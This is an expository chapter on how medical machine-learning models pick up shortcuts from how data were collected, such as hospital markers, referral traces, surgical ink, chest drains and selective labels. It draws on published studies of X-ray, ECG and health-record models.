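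The amount of training data also affects whether a network learns a shortcut. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The description has a fixed part, the length of the rule, and a part that grows with every example the rule predicts badly. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.3 bits per label, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter description below 4,500 examples, and the intended rule does above that number.

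Experiments on handwritten digits used two kinds of planted feature to test how the amount of training data affects which feature a network uses. The first was the digit's colour, a simple but unreliable predictor of the label. Networks used colour when they had little data and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. The second was a pattern at the edge of the image, drawn from a different set for each source of data. The patterns predicted the label very well, but a network had to memorise many of them. In this case, networks used shape at first and switched to the patterns when they had more data. Across all the experiments, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. Real features overlap more than these did, so switches in real data are probably less clear-cut.

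More examples gathered the same way never remove a planted association from the data, but they can lead a model to stop relying on a crude shortcut if the intended features predict better. They can also give the model enough material to learn a subtle shortcut, such as recognising where each example came from. Marty and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on broad data needs fewer examples to learn complex rules. This presumably applies to unwanted rules too.

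### When using the proxy is harmless

A planted feature does no harm if the pathway is the same in use as it was in training and prediction is the only goal. If a clinic receives its patients through the pathway that selected the 500 people, then half of the marked patients it sees are ill, and a model that ignored the mark would make worse predictions there. Griffith and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the result of a COVID-19 test. If people get tested for similar reasons across the UK, a model developed in London will work well in the North East of England, even though the people tested are far from typical. It will work less well for predicting who in the general population is infected.

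The second condition excludes questions about causes. Fever helps predict infection whether it is a cause or a consequence, so a doctor who only wants a prediction doesn't need to know which. But a model's reliance on the X-ray mark is no reason to think that the mark affects a patient's health.

The first condition is harder to guarantee because a useful test or model tends to change which people are referred for it. The exercise heart scan lost specificity this way once cardiologists began to use it routinely.

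## What do models learn when cases and non-cases come from different places?

Spectrum bias can affect training data as well as studies of medical tests, especially when the cases and non-cases come from different places. Developers often pool images from several hospitals to get enough of them. Hospitals differ in how many of their patients are ill and how severely, but also in their scanners, printed labels and how they store files. A model trained on the pooled images can therefore predict illness partly by recognising the hospital.

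### Pneumonia at three hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this question using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Source | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
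| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The team gives two likely reasons for the high figure at Mount Sinai. Most of its X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The software that turned Mount Sinai's written reports into labels also applied a looser standard, counting pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

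They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and then tested each version on images that were not in its training data. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

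The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The combined score can be higher than both because the AUC compares a random case with a random non-case, and in about 73% of such pairs from the combined data, the case comes from Mount Sinai and the non-case from NIH. A model can get all those pairs right by ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the images by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

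A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. It relied heavily on the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side, but it could also identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

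Using a single hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Another network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

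The pooled model's score on the pooled data was a very poor guide to its performance elsewhere. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled data but only 0.815 at Indiana. That was still higher than the AUC of either single-hospital model there, so these figures don't show that pooling made the model worse. Indiana also had only 39 images with pneumonia, too few to rank the three models with any confidence.

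### Changing only the prevalence gap

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets. Each contained 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and 5% of the total had pneumonia. Men and women were equally likely to have it. The datasets differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

In the table, "hospital alone" is the AUC a model would get by ranking patients only by their hospital, which can be calculated from the prevalences. The "internal" score is for new images from the same two hospitals.

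| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well at Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When pneumonia was nine times as common at one hospital as at the other, which the paper rounds to tenfold, the internal AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.807 or 0.860, depending on which hospital had more cases. At Indiana the AUC fell from 0.732 to 0.703 or 0.650. A 99-fold difference raised the internal AUC and lowered the Indiana AUC still further. A developer who chose among these five models by internal AUC would have picked the one that did worst at Indiana.

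This is a real version of the hypothetical in which some of 1,000 people had a mark on their X-rays. In the balanced dataset, the hospital carries no information about pneumonia. In the datasets with a ninefold gap, the sampling alone makes the odds of pneumonia about ten times as high at one hospital as at the other, and the network learns to use that difference.

The small number of cases at Indiana is again the weak point. The unbalanced models' internal gains over the balanced model are statistically clear, and so is the gap between each unbalanced model's internal score and its score at Indiana. It is less certain that the unbalanced models do worse than the balanced one at Indiana. The 95% confidence intervals there overlap, running from 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced model and from 0.548 to 0.752 for the model trained with 9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai. Still, all four unbalanced models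 scored lower there than the balanced one, and a larger imbalance between the training hospitals went with a lower score, whichever hospital had more cases. Such a regular pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

### COVID-19 cases from one source, everyone else from another

The gap is largest when all the cases come from one source and all the non-cases from another. Many researchers built COVID-19 datasets this way in 2020 because few hospitals had published X-rays of both kinds. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025), citing a 2021 paper by Michael Roberts and colleagues, reports that their models often reached accuracies above 99% but were mostly judged unusable in clinics. Dack and Dai suggest one possible reason: some studies may have put images of the same patient in both the training and the test data.

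DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, followed the usual method to see what such models learn. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, collected from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. The second, meant to be fairer, combined 1,596 COVID-19 images and 96,270 other images from two collections published by the same research team, both from the Valencia region of Spain. But the non-cases came from one hospital and the cases from several, and the two collections covered different years.

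Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it, but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on their own data and poorly on the other dataset, so taking cases and non-cases from the same region wasn't enough to prevent the drop.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several other explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem. The two datasets might also have defined COVID-19 differently, since X-rays printed in journals tend to show visible disease, while many people with a positive laboratory test have clear lungs. But the gap remained when the team counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

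To find out what the networks were using, the team made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted left–right markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders. The researchers then altered these features. In one test, they swapped the markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and an image of a patient without it. The odds of COVID-19 that the network gave rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the ill one. Out of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

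Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, ran an even more direct test by swapping the sources of the two classes. They had X-rays with and without COVID-19 from both a Spanish image bank and COVIDx, a collection assembled from six online repositories. They trained four networks on COVIDx cases and Spanish non-cases. On new images from the same sources, the networks detected 84% to 94% of COVID-19 cases. When the cases were Spanish and the non-cases came from COVIDx, the networks detected only 4% to 8%, whereas tossing a coin would have found about half. Results this far below chance are hard to explain unless the networks had mainly learned to recognise where an image came from.

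Detection rates were lower but more consistent for networks trained only on the Spanish bank, which supplied both cases and non-cases. They detected 59% to 71% of the Spanish cases and 57% to 72% of the COVIDx cases. These figures are probably closer to what the networks could really do at the time, and they are too low for a screening test.

Dhont and colleagues removed the obvious markers by blanking out everything except the lungs, but this made little difference. Networks trained on COVIDx still scored far higher on COVIDx than on the Spanish images. They concluded that the networks were responding to overall brightness and contrast. The networks may also have used the outline of the lungs, which blanking leaves in place.

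### When an outside test has the same shortcut

A fall in performance at a new hospital is good evidence that a model has learned something local, but a model that performs well there may still be using a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or back to front, in both of their datasets. If COVID-19 patients are more often men in both places, for example, a network can use sex as a proxy without performing worse at the new hospital. Patients' shoulder positions also differed between cases and non-cases in a similar way in the two datasets.

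The team therefore concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of it had disappeared on the outside data, and shared shortcuts could explain some of the rest. This is plausible, but "a minority" is an informed estimate because they did not measure how much each shared feature contributed.

### Can networks still recognise the source?

The large public X-ray collections are still easy to tell apart. Dack and Dai took 100,000 images from each of four popular ones: the NIH collection, CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and PadChest from Spain. They converted all the images to the same size and file format, and trained networks to identify which collection each image came from. They then repeated the test with less and less of the image. The table shows the results for their best network.

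| What the network saw | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| Area around the lungs, with the top corners blacked out | 99% |
| Heart and lungs only | 99% |
| Area around the lungs, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 94% |
| Thin outlines of the organs | 89% |
| Area around the lungs, with all pixels shuffled | 63% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 25% |

Shuffling the pixels destroys every shape and leaves only the mix of light and dark, so brightness values alone were enough to do much better than guessing. Some of these differences may have arisen after the images left the hospitals. Another group's software had already converted the PadChest images, and two of the four collections originally came in a different file format from the others. A collection pathway includes whatever people do to the files afterwards, and such processing may leave traces too faint for a human to see.

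*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reports nearly the same result on the same four collections, with an overall score of 0.993 out of 1. The collections also differ greatly in how common diseases are. Among the images selected for the study, 10.3% from CheXpert were labelled as showing a collapsed lung, compared with 0.2% from PadChest. Pooling the two without correcting for this difference gives a network the same opportunity to predict disease from an image's source that Zech and colleagues created on purpose.

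Neither of these 2025 studies shows that diagnostic models use an image's source for diagnosis, since a network can recognise the source without relying on it. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven kinds of network to diagnose disease, but each network learned from one collection at a time, so the source was the same for every training image and could not help separate the ill from the healthy. Performance still often collapsed on other collections. One network trained on MIMIC-CXR scored an AUC of 0.879 there and about 0.5 on each of the other three.

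Poor labels may be part of the reason. Two radiologists reviewed 120 images from each of two collections, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Two closely related networks trained on CheXpert also scored very differently on PadChest (0.590 and 0.880), and the researchers trained each network only once. These experiments are therefore good evidence that X-ray models can fail to transfer, but we can't learn much from them about why.

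Models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, can also differ in ways that an internal test doesn't reveal. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, describes two models for detecting a weakly pumping heart, one trained in Massachusetts and the other at Keio University Hospital. Both had an AUC of 0.914 on their own data, but on outside data the first scored 0.905 and the second 0.856.

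It is less clear whether medical foundation models have this problem. These models learn general patterns from a very large collection of data, usually without diagnostic labels, before developers adapt them to particular tasks. *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance* reports that one such model, pretrained on 983,200 ECGs, could still detect a weakly pumping heart when the demographic mix of its training data was skewed. But that experiment tested the effect of patient demographics, and a model could do well on it while still recognising the hospital or the machine. Dack and Dai worry that a foundation model might see a disease only within a narrow range of brightness and texture, and then miss cases that look different. A model that learns general patterns in images probably also learns the patterns that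 identify their source, so broad pretraining is little reason to assume the shortcut has gone.

### Clear-cut cases and very healthy controls

A model can also learn the wrong rule from X-rays without hospital markings if the people who assembled the dataset left out the difficult examples. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients. Of these, 100 have pneumonia, which makes part of the lung look white on an X-ray, 200 have fluid on the lungs from heart failure, which also looks white, and 700 have clear lungs. A careful reader can tell pneumonia from fluid by its finer pattern.

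If the training data include everyone, only 100 of the 300 patients with white lungs have pneumonia, so the network has to learn the finer pattern to do well. If the developers leave out the heart failure patients to get a clean comparison, every patient with white lungs has pneumonia and nobody else does, so whiteness gives the right answer every time. Networks tend to stop learning once a simple feature has removed most of their errors, so this one may never learn the finer pattern. In the clinic, it would then flag all 300 patients with white lungs and be wrong about 200 of them.

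White lungs are a real sign of pneumonia, unlike a hospital's lettering, but the selection has made them look much more reliable than they are. Patients with white lungs but no pneumonia have no chance of entering the data, so the selection ratio for white lungs in the odds formula is infinite.

In *Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence*, Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters when detecting severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve, from the ECGs of 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients. They trained one network to distinguish severe stenosis from everything else. They trained another on the extremes only, after removing everyone with mild or moderate stenosis or certain other valve problems.

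| Trained on | Tested on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | All patients | 0.87 | 80% | 81% |
| Extremes | Extremes | 0.91 | 84% | 84% |
| Extremes | All patients | 0.86 | 83% | 73% |

The network trained on the extremes looked better than it was. When the team tested it on everyone, its AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.86 and its specificity fell by 11 percentage points. But it was still nearly as good as the other network, which had an AUC of 0.87. In this case, leaving out the difficult patients mostly inflated the estimate of accuracy and did little damage to the model. Tseng and colleagues call the effect modest.

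The harm may have been modest because only about 9.5% of the test patients without severe stenosis were borderline, with mild or moderate stenosis. Even if the network had wrongly flagged all of them, its specificity would have fallen only to about 76%. The rest of the drop, to 73%, must have come from other patients, most likely those with the other valve problems that the team had removed from the training data. The harm could be greater in a task where look-alike conditions are common, as with heart failure and pneumonia, or where one crude feature separates the extremes perfectly.

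The severity of the cases matters too. According to *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* (2025), a related ECG model missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones.

Datasets of this kind are still common. In *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026) warn that software vendors' collections may contain too many X-rays with obvious disease, and that early studies of medical AI often recruit cases and controls separately. The World Health Organization recommends using software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis screening in some settings, for people aged 15 and over, but advises health programmes to run a short trial on the people they routinely screen, because accuracy measured on a vendor's images may not hold for them.

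## What do models learn from the decision to refer, test or treat?

Even within one hospital, doctors handle patients differently depending on what they suspect. A doctor who suspects a serious disease may order a test sooner, choose a different scanner or start treatment at once. These actions leave traces in the record, and a model can learn to predict the disease from those traces instead of from signs of the disease itself.

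Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with a painful hip, and 100 of them have a fracture. A nurse suspects a fracture in 80 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. The nurse marks the scan requests for these 260 patients as urgent, and urgent patients go to a scanner that produces slightly darker images. Of the 260 darker images, 80 (31%) come from patients with a fracture, compared with 20 of the other 740 (2.7%). A model that measured only how dark each image was would have an AUC of 0.80 for predicting fractures.

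Nobody is missing from these data, so the selection ratio in the odds formula is 1 for everyone. Darkness is still a planted feature, because the pathway created its link with fractures. But a dark image gives some information about the patient, because it reflects the nurse's opinion, which is often right. An X-ray label that predicts illness only because most healthy people with that label were left out of the data gives no information about the patient.

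### Hip fractures and the route to the scanner

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) looked for traces like this in 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. For each X-ray, the team collected five facts about the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the department, the scanner, the waiting times and whether the order was marked "priority".

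They used a neural network pretrained on everyday photographs to extract features from each X-ray, then tried to predict all 20 variables from those features. Every prediction was better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for order priority and 0.78 for fracture, so the features predicted order priority about as well as they predicted a broken hip.

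The hospital-process variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, better than the image did, and adding the image to them did not improve the prediction. The best model combined the image, the patient variables and the process variables, and reached an AUC of 0.91.

None of this proves that the image model was using the traces. To find out, the team built smaller test sets containing all 207 fracture X-rays from the original test set and a similar number without fractures. They chose the X-rays without fractures in four ways.

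| How the team chose X-rays without fractures | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital-process variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone, which some developers already do, would have revealed almost nothing. Adding symptoms to the matching also made fractures about equally common on the two main scanners, which fits the team's suspicion that staff route patients differently according to their symptoms.

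The model had little chance to learn what a fracture looks like. Only 572 of its training images had one, and the team shrank every image to 299 × 299 pixels and then summarised it in ten numbers, which might have removed any trace of a fine crack. The labels came from software that read the radiologists' notes, so some images labelled as fractures may not have shown one.

### A fracture model that passed the same check

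Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on a hip-fracture model that William Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random test set and the matched one.

The two models differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which differences mattered. Gale's team had about twice as many training images, and 12% of them showed fractures. All their patients came from emergency departments, and people had checked some of the labels. A separate network first found the hip joint and cropped the image around it, which removed the edges where scanners often leave identifying marks. The fracture model then received the cropped image at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

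The Adelaide records also contained fewer variables to match on, so the model could have used a trace that nobody recorded. That seems unlikely to explain much of its performance. The process variables reached only 0.89 in New York, where they were more strongly linked with fracture, and triage decisions alone would probably not produce 0.99. More likely, the model detected the fractures themselves. A trace may be easy to detect and still add almost nothing when the disease is clearly visible in the image and the model has enough training examples.

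*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Adelaide model detected 98% of all hip fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are harder to see, so the gap doesn't imply that the model used a shortcut, but these are also the cases where a shortcut would help a model most.

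### What the hour of a blood test reveals

Order priority and the choice of scanner are traces of referral, and the decision to run a test also leaves traces, even when the result is normal. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test ordered at 4 am, 85.4% were alive about three years later. Among those with an abnormal count at 4 pm, 93.0% of patients with a low count and 91.4% of patients with a high count were alive. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am for people who are well. Part of the difference is because most patients tested at that hour are already in hospital, but the hour still predicted survival after the researchers allowed for this.

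They then compared how well timing and results predicted survival across 210 kinds of test for which patients had two consecutive measurements. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the interval between the two tests. For 36 kinds of test, neither timing nor results improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 kinds, which is 68% of the remaining 174 and 56% of all 210. Using both usually gave the best predictions.

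Having a test ordered was also associated with survival for 233 of the 272 kinds of test in the whole study, and usually with worse survival. The exceptions included cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups.

Sicker people also get more tests. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical-risk classes among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Human researchers can misread such patterns too. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients that scientists first attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sickest patients.

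*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's performance came from testing patterns. The study used 2.8 million measurements from 3,905 patients in Munich with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. The model predicted which of 162 complications would newly appear in a patient's record within two years, with an average AUC of 0.734. A model that saw only the number of measurements and the time they spanned reached 0.649. Testing patterns alone therefore predict a fair amount, but the test results improve the predictions. The full model evidently depended on those results, because its AUC fell to 0.57 when the researchers scrambled which result belonged to which kind of test without changing the amount of testing.

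This is compatible with the Boston findings. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models, each covering one kind of test, while the Munich model combined 39. The Munich team also tried to weaken the traces of doctors' testing decisions. They used only routine tests, averaged repeats from the same day and filled in missing values so that the model's input didn't show which tests a doctor had ordered. Many routine tests come in fixed panels, so a sodium result usually reflects an order for the whole panel rather than a doctor's concern about sodium. Developers can therefore partly control how far a model relies on testing patterns.

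### Ink around a mole

Surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before they cut it out for examination. The ink appears in the photograph and shows that someone had decided to test the mole.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a direct test of this. The researchers photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without violet surgical ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. They gave all three sets to a neural network trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe.

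| Images | Melanomas detected | Benign moles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| With ink, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The same moles appear in every row, so the 41 extra false alarms in the second row must come from the ink or from some other change between the two photographs. Maps of the pixels that most influenced the network also highlighted the ink. The network probably learned to associate ink with melanoma because ink was more common around melanomas than around benign moles in the training data, but the researchers offer this only as a possibility. Cropped photographs also produced fewer false alarms than uncropped photographs of unmarked skin, which suggests that something else in the surrounding skin was causing false alarms or that the network did better with a closer view.

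Ink can mislead a model in this way only if it is more common in one class than in the other. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that distinguished melanomas that had spread into deeper skin from those that had not. Because all of the lesions needed surgery, the researchers thought ink was probably less of a problem and kept the images that contained it. They acknowledge that surgeons may still outline the thicker, more suspicious lesions more often.

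### Drains that show a patient has been treated

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. The standard treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Any X-ray that shows a drain for this condition was therefore taken after a doctor diagnosed it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network trained on the NIH's public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had not been treated with a drain. The team then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was present. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. It therefore did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually harmless.

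Untreated cases may also be harder to see, since doctors sometimes leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself. But *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that networks respond to the drain. Networks trained on the NIH collection and on CheXpert gave pneumothorax a higher confidence score when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition.

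This shortcut also explained much of the difference in how well networks performed on men and women, which researchers had suspected was due to anatomy. In CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. When Olesen and colleagues tested a network on groups of men and women in which equal shares had drains, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

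It isn't clear how common drains are in these data. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their NIH test set, but fewer than half of the cases had drains according to the annotations that Olesen and colleagues used for the same collection. The treated cases still complicate research on newer models, such as those that handle both images and text. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its main experiment on a second collection partly for this reason.

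Olesen and colleagues also found that a network for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, may have learned to rely on signs of heart monitoring. Among people without the condition, 95% of the X-rays in the group the network handled worst showed heart-monitor cables, compared with 10% in the group it handled best. Among people with the condition, the pattern was reversed, with cables in 50% of the worst group and 99% of the best. The researchers, who are not radiologists, labelled only 100 images from each group, so the result is a strong lead but not settled.

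### When treatment changes the outcome

Treatment can also mislead a model when the model's input doesn't show it. In the 1990s, US researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one program learned the surprising rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

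The rule was true of the data because patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was good enough to bring their death rate below average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner. But a hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. Although they could have corrected the asthma rule, they worried that the networks might have learned similar rules that nobody could see. They preferred logistic regression, a simpler method that had learned the same pattern but let them change the weight on asthma by hand.

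Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on 9,847 of the patients, and it learned the asthma rule again. It also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and they suspect the same cause. The model gave a lower risk score to patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had not been tested, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

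### Is expert judgement legitimate information?

Agniel and colleagues argue that treating all such traces as noise throws away useful information. A blood test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience and examination of the patient, much of which nobody records. The nurse in the hip example may have noticed that a patient couldn't put weight on one leg. If that observation reaches the model only through the choice of scanner, a model that uses that choice will make better predictions than one that doesn't.

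This argument is good when the model runs after the expert has acted and makes the decision alone. Badgeley and colleagues accept that such a model can benefit from patient and process information, even if nobody knows the model is using it. They are more worried about a model that gives a radiologist a risk score. The radiologist already knows that the patient is old and has had a fall, and may count those facts twice if the score includes them without the radiologist knowing. The team simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. This combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and patient variables together. The loss is small, but the simulation used a simple formula, and real radiologists might do better or worse.

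The argument fails if the model has to be used before the expert makes a judgment. Suppose the emergency department uses the hip model to decide which patients are urgent. The nurse no longer sorts them, and everyone goes to the ordinary scanner, so the darkness of the image no longer reflects the nurse's opinion, which was real information. A model that learned only the darkness will now give all 1,000 patients a 2.7% risk of fracture, although 10% of them have one. Its AUC will fall from 0.80 to 0.50.

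The pneumothorax network has this problem with patients who have not yet been treated, and the pneumonia model would have had it with patients just arriving at the hospital. Whether the asthma rule is a mistake therefore depends on what the model is for. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of lecture slides, describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer's forecast doesn't change the care that people with asthma get, so they will continue to survive at the rate the model learned.

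One way to check whether a model predicts complications before doctors suspect them is to exclude those that doctors may already be investigating. Lübberstedt and colleagues removed every complication recorded within 90 days of the last blood test used by the model. The AUC for death hardly changed (0.697 to 0.696), while the AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. The model still predicted all eight groups of complications better than chance, so it wasn't merely detecting tests that led straight to a diagnosis. But a doctor may suspect a slow disease for more than 90 days before recording it, so some of the remaining signal could still come from the doctor's suspicion.

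None of these studies ran the same model before and after an expert's decision, which would be the clearest test. Even where the expert acts first, the trace of that decision in the data lasts only as long as the habits that produce it. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model built on their hospitals' routines might be useful only there, and would need updating as those routines changed. Using the model may itself change the routines. If a nurse starts to mark patients as urgent because the model gave them a high score, the next version will be trained on data that reflect the earlier model's scores as well as the nurse's judgment.

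## What happens when only some examples get a checked label?

The decision to test a patient leaves traces in the record and also determines whether the record contains a reliable diagnosis. Developers can leave out patients without a reliable diagnosis, count them as healthy, or label them by a weaker standard, such as whether they came back ill.

Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 patients whose records are identical in every feature a model uses. At each clinic, 100 patients look unwell to the doctor, and 40 of them have a disease. The other 900 look well, and 20 of them have it, so the true risk is 6% at both clinics. The first clinic tests only the patients who look unwell, and the second tests everyone. Follow-up at the first clinic would find 10 of the 20 cases it missed, with no false alarms.

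| Treatment of untested patients | Risk learned for the first clinic | Risk learned for the second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 40% | 6% |
| Counted as healthy | 4% | 6% |
| Labelled by follow-up | 5% | 6% |

The clinic's name becomes a planted feature in every row. The first clinic's patients seem far sicker than the second's if developers leave out untested patients, but healthier if developers count untested patients as healthy.

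### When the person who chooses knows more than the model

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave the problem in the first row of the table its usual name. Labels are selective when a human decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. The paper's main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person, and the judge may have noticed things in the courtroom that nobody wrote down.

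Doctors have the same advantage over a model. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, point out that a doctor can see how much pain patients are in or how sick they look. Tested patients can therefore have a higher risk than untested patients with the same records. This is why the model in the example learns a risk of 40% for the first clinic.

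Selective labels also make the finished model hard to evaluate. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working with a company that wanted to use machine learning to approve small loans. The company could use repayment records to check who was right when the model would refuse an applicant whom a loan officer had approved. But it had no such records for applicants the officer had refused and the model would approve, because those loans were never made.

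Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around this problem with a method they called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. The method starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and counts as detained those the model rates riskiest, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. It then compares the failure-to-return rate among the remaining defendants with the rate among those the stricter judge released. This avoids guessing what detained defendants would have done, but it works only if the judges receive similar cases, and it can't evaluate a model that would release people whom even the lenient judges detained.

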